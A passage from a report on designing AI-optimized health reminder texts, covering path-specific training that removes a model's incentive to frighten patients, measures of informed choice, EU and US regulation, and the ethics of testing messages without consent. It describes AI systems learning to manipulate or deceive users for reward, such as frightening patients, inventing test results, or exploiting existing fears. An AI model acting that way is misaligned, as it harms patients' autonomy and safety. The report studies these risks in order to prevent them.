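| Reorder link with balanced facts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Frightening story with a link | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

To calculate the last column, the designers pick a default action, such as the clinic's plain reminder, and predict how frightened the patient would be after it. They then predict whether she would refill if she got the new text but felt only that much fear. In symbols, the score of a message a is

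score(a) = E[Y(a, Z_default)]

where Z_default is the fear that the default would have produced. The frightening story still frightens people, but the model gets no credit for it.

For the default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest a policy the designers trust, a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or the delicate part's value at the start. For a clinic, these would be its plain reminder, the usual rise and fall of patients' worries, and each patient's worry before the text. The default must not depend on what the system does, because the system could then earn reward by changing it.

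An example shows how the path-specific approach differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. A penalty of 11 points for pushing would prevent this, but only because the designers know exactly what to penalize. The path-specific agent takes the long path without any penalty. If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path.

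The same gap would exist in health care, where a path-specific system would have no incentive to frighten a patient but could still exploit a fear she already had. Path-specific training probably wouldn't have stopped the therapy chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues from giving harmful advice to users who were already vulnerable.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose interest in a topic grows whenever they see it. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations moved them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if its side effects are unlikely to be harmful. A daily text containing only a reorder link might convince some patients that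 they are in danger, so a service would still have to measure patients' fear.

Estimating the score is the harder problem. A trial can randomize the text, but not how frightened each person feels after reading it, and the people it frightens may differ in other ways that affect refills. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects for a series of texts. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, but simulated patients have so far been poor substitutes for real ones. For now, the idea is more useful for deciding what to leave out of a reward than as a formula a clinic could apply.

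### Measuring informed choice

Screening researchers already have ways to measure whether a choice was informed. The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001, assesses what people know about a test and how they feel about having it, then records whether they have it. Knowledge is classed as good or poor and attitude as for or against, which gives eight possible combinations. Only two count as informed, those in which a person with good knowledge either wants the test and has it or doesn't want it and declines.

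A model rewarded on this measure receives the same reward for an informed refusal as for an informed acceptance, so it has no consistent incentive to push people either way. It could still increase its reward by changing people's attitudes, because their choices will then match the attitudes it instilled. To prevent this, the service can ask about attitudes before sending the message.

Decisional conflict is how unsure people feel about a choice. The usual questionnaire, Annette O'Connor's Decisional Conflict Scale, has 16 statements about whether people feel informed, clear about their values, supported and certain. People who score below 25 out of 100 tend to follow through on their decisions, and those who score above 37.5 tend to delay. A four-question version called SURE would fit into a text conversation.

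Rewarding a model only for low conflict would be dangerous. The claim "prevents most strokes" would make a patient feel surer than the accurate figures would, and a patient who learns about a real drawback may reasonably feel less sure for a while. The scale is safer as a test before release, alongside questions about facts. If people answer those questions well but feel more conflicted, the model may be explaining things badly. If their conflict and knowledge both fall, it is probably misleading them.

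These measures generally suit release tests better than training. A model trained on a quiz will learn to supply the answers ("Remember, it's 1 in 100") without explaining them, so the release test needs questions that training never used. The test also needs many patients. If 60% answer the main question correctly after a balanced leaflet, reliably detecting a drop to 55% takes about 1,530 answers per group. If only 30% of patients reply, the service has to ask about 5,100 per group, and those who reply may not be typical.

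### What the model may write and know

A service can let an algorithm choose among messages that clinicians have approved, as REINFORCE did with its 128 texts, or let a language model write freely. Approving messages in advance prevents invented facts and keeps review manageable. A clinician who spends three minutes on each of 200 messages can review them all in 10 hours. Reviewing 50,000 individually written texts would take 278 hours, even at 20 seconds each, and the service would need to repeat this for every new batch.

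Approving messages in advance limits how closely they can respond to what a person has said, which helps explain why people in the exercise study preferred the model's own messages to fixed templates. But no trial in the earlier sections found that freely written texts change recorded behavior more than approved ones. For one-way reminders, a sensible compromise is for a model to draft hundreds of texts and clinicians to approve the good ones. This doesn't work for conversations, because nobody knows what the patient will ask. The Chinese school chatbot answered from a database that experts had checked, which makes invented answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

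Even if every message is approved, an algorithm that chooses who receives each one could send information about side effects to some groups more often than others. Reviewers can test for this by counting how often each group receives each fact. If a model writes the messages itself, they can also submit the same patient record twice, changing only the education or postcode, and check whether either message leaves out facts the other includes.

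The safest data for tailoring are facts that the patient would expect the clinic to use: her drug, refill date, language, usual pharmacy and anything she has told the service for this purpose. A service should not use weaknesses that a model infers from her behavior. If cost might be the problem, the service can ask her. This limit probably makes messages only slightly less persuasive, since personal information added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

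### Opting out, disclosure, review and stopping

Patients should be able to opt out of one kind of message and still get the rest, since someone who is tired of refill texts may still want test results. Replies such as "PAUSE", "PLAIN" (for unoptimized reminders) and "STOP" would give the service more information than a single opt-out option does. Few people bother to opt out of messages they dislike, so the service should also ask a random sample whether they want to continue. The messages would then reach somewhat fewer people, mostly because those who didn't want them would stop getting them.

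The service should tell patients who wrote each message, who benefits if they follow it, and how the service chose it. This prevents an insurer from writing in the clinic's name without patients knowing. A short text has little room for these details, so it could link to a page that gives them and lists the other versions in use.

Human reviewers tend to check less carefully when most drafts are fine. A service can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%. If they also find 8 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 10 in total, and about 2 got through.

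The service needs to set its stopping thresholds before launch, for example for misunderstanding, opt-outs, falls or emergency visits. If staff check each month's new data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless program has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That would be a problem in a drug trial, but it is tolerable here because an alarm only means going back to the plain reminder. Shang and colleagues recommend "sunset clauses" for defaults with a strong influence, so that permission to use them expires unless someone renews it. The same rule would suit a trained model.

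### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these limits compulsory. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions for the Act's ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must sell, deploy or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The distorted behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

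The manipulation can be unintentional. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards them. If a clinic trained a model to increase prescription refills and the model learned to invent test results, the clinic could not excuse itself by saying it had asked only for refills. The Commission is more lenient about incidental errors if the provider warned users and built in safeguards, but only for systems that aren't used in sensitive areas such as health.

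The Commission's idea of an informed decision resembles the measures above. People need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their behavior. The Commission also cites a court ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so a claim like "halves your risk" could mislead even when it is accurate.

The requirement of significant harm leaves a lot outside the ban. The smoking example in this table comes from the Commission, and the other two rows apply the Commission's conditions to invented messages.

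| Message | Deceptive or manipulative technique | Significant harm likely | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flu text falsely says a dose is reserved | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking | Yes | No, only temporary discomfort | No |
| A chatbot falsely tells a woman who faints that her doctor forbids her to stop her tablets | Yes | Yes, from falls | Probably |

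The smoking example is hard to reconcile with Hausman and Welch's objection to subliminal messages about brushing teeth. The Commission is stricter about medical treatment, saying clinicians may use subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or rehabilitation if they follow medical standards and have the patient's explicit consent.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban doesn't cover exploiting loneliness, though the first one could. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but they may consider particular individuals when messages are highly personalized. This partly addresses the concern that a system could harm a few people and still pass a test based on the average person.

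The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Many refill texting systems may never count as high-risk, but medical device software that needs outside assessment does.

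The transparency rules, which have applied since August 2, 2026 (the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*), require chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. The amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could help a service check whether some groups get worse messages.

### American rules and the WHO's guidance

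The United States has no general equivalent of the EU ban. Its federal rules mostly deal with who pays for a message, what the software does and how often people get messages on their phones.

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main federal rule on medical privacy, generally requires a patient's written authorization before a clinic or health plan uses her records for marketing. Refill reminders for a drug she currently takes don't count as marketing, as long as any payment from the drug's maker covers no more than the reasonable cost of sending them. Government guidance extends this exception to prescriptions that lapsed within the past 90 days. The payment limit doesn't apply to a Medicare plan's bonus for good adherence ratings, because Medicare doesn't make the drug.

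The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and some software that advises clinicians who can check its reasoning for themselves. A chatbot that tells patients whether to change their dose fits neither exemption. The FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce device rules on low-risk software that coaches or prompts patients to manage their conditions, a policy that would probably cover most refill texts.

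Federal telephone rules allow health care providers to send some automated texts, including prescription notices, without prior consent. The texts must be free to the recipient and offer an opt-out that takes effect immediately. Providers can send at most one a day and three a week, so daily messages like REINFORCE's would need consent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial messages without proving intent, but it generally has no authority over nonprofit hospitals. Since 2025, California health facilities have had to label clinical messages written by generative AI and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message.

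None of these federal rules requires a sender to check whether patients understood a message. A refill text that left out a drug's drawbacks could comply with the privacy and telephone rules.

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot fine anyone, but its guidance covers more of the problem. In 2021 it set out six principles for AI in health: protect autonomy, promote well-being and safety, ensure transparency, foster accountability, ensure equity, and keep AI responsive and sustainable. *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* assesses the WHO's own health chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., against them. In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large generative models, which recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release and publish results broken down by type of user, such as age, race or disability. Such an audit could reveal that a model treats most patients well but manipulates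 a few. The principles don't specify how to weigh autonomy against well-being when they conflict, as they do when a frightening text would prevent some strokes.

### Testing messages on people who haven't agreed

Several of these limits depend on randomized comparisons, and a clinic can't easily ask 50,000 people to consent to a comparison of two reminders. Asking would also change the result, because the consent request would itself act as a reminder.

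The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, allows an ethics board to waive consent if the study carries no more than minimal risk and would be impractical without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers should inform people afterward where appropriate. The rule defines research as systematic work designed to produce generalizable knowledge, so it may not cover a clinic that compares two messages only to improve its own service. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* describes this kind of work at NYU Langone, a New York health system that ran 10 randomized tests in a year for $350,000. The paper notes that evaluating minor changes to usual care may count as quality improvement, and that randomization alone doesn't necessarily make an evaluation research.

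Researchers have also used online platforms to avoid handling personal data. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19*, a vaccination experiment in six countries, Meta's system randomly assigned the ads and the researchers saw only totals, which protected privacy. Their ethics board exempted the study. They didn't seek consent, and the people who saw the ads didn't know they were in an experiment. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers the risk of such tests usually minimal. For sensitive topics or messages that might be manipulative, it suggests using a platform the researchers control, so that they can get consent or explain the study afterward.

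Many people dislike randomized tests of two options even when they would accept either one. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. It prints the checklist on their badges, hangs it on a poster, or randomly assigns patients to doctors with one or the other. People tended to approve of the badge and the poster but object to the comparison.

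Meyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may think that a hospital needs consent to impose something on half its patients but not on all of them. People may also assume that experts already know what works, but the scientists' poor forecasts in the CVS study contradict this.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute the finding in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. Suppose half of a clinic's patients rate text A at 2 out of 5 and text B at 4, and the other half do the reverse. Each text averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment at 2 because it might give them the text they dislike, its average is a point lower than either text's, although nobody rated it below their own least favorite. After correcting the statistics for this, Dietvorst and colleagues found no special aversion to experiments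 in the seven scenarios they tested. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then reported that people can object to an experiment while approving of the options it compares.

Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct repetition reproduced the aversion perfectly. The aversion therefore seems real in at least some of the original scenarios, but it is uncertain how far it extends to something as minor as comparing two refill texts. A clinic can find out by describing its planned test to a sample of its own patients.

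Refusing to test messages has drawbacks, even if patients object to testing. In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a talk to researchers, Meyer (2019) argues that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment because they control the means of randomization. She told Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that she wanted policies based on evidence rather than on the intuitions of people who happen to run a company or a hospital. A clinic usually needs nobody's permission to send everyone an untested frightening text, but it may need an ethics board's approval to compare that text with a plain reminder.

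That argument is strongest when the clinic would willingly send any of the texts to everyone. The clinic could tell all patients at sign-up that it compares messages, and let them choose the standard version. An independent board could approve the texts and the stopping rules, and the clinic could publish the results. If a text might deceive people, frighten them or steer a choice that depends on their values, the clinic should get individual consent or leave the text out.
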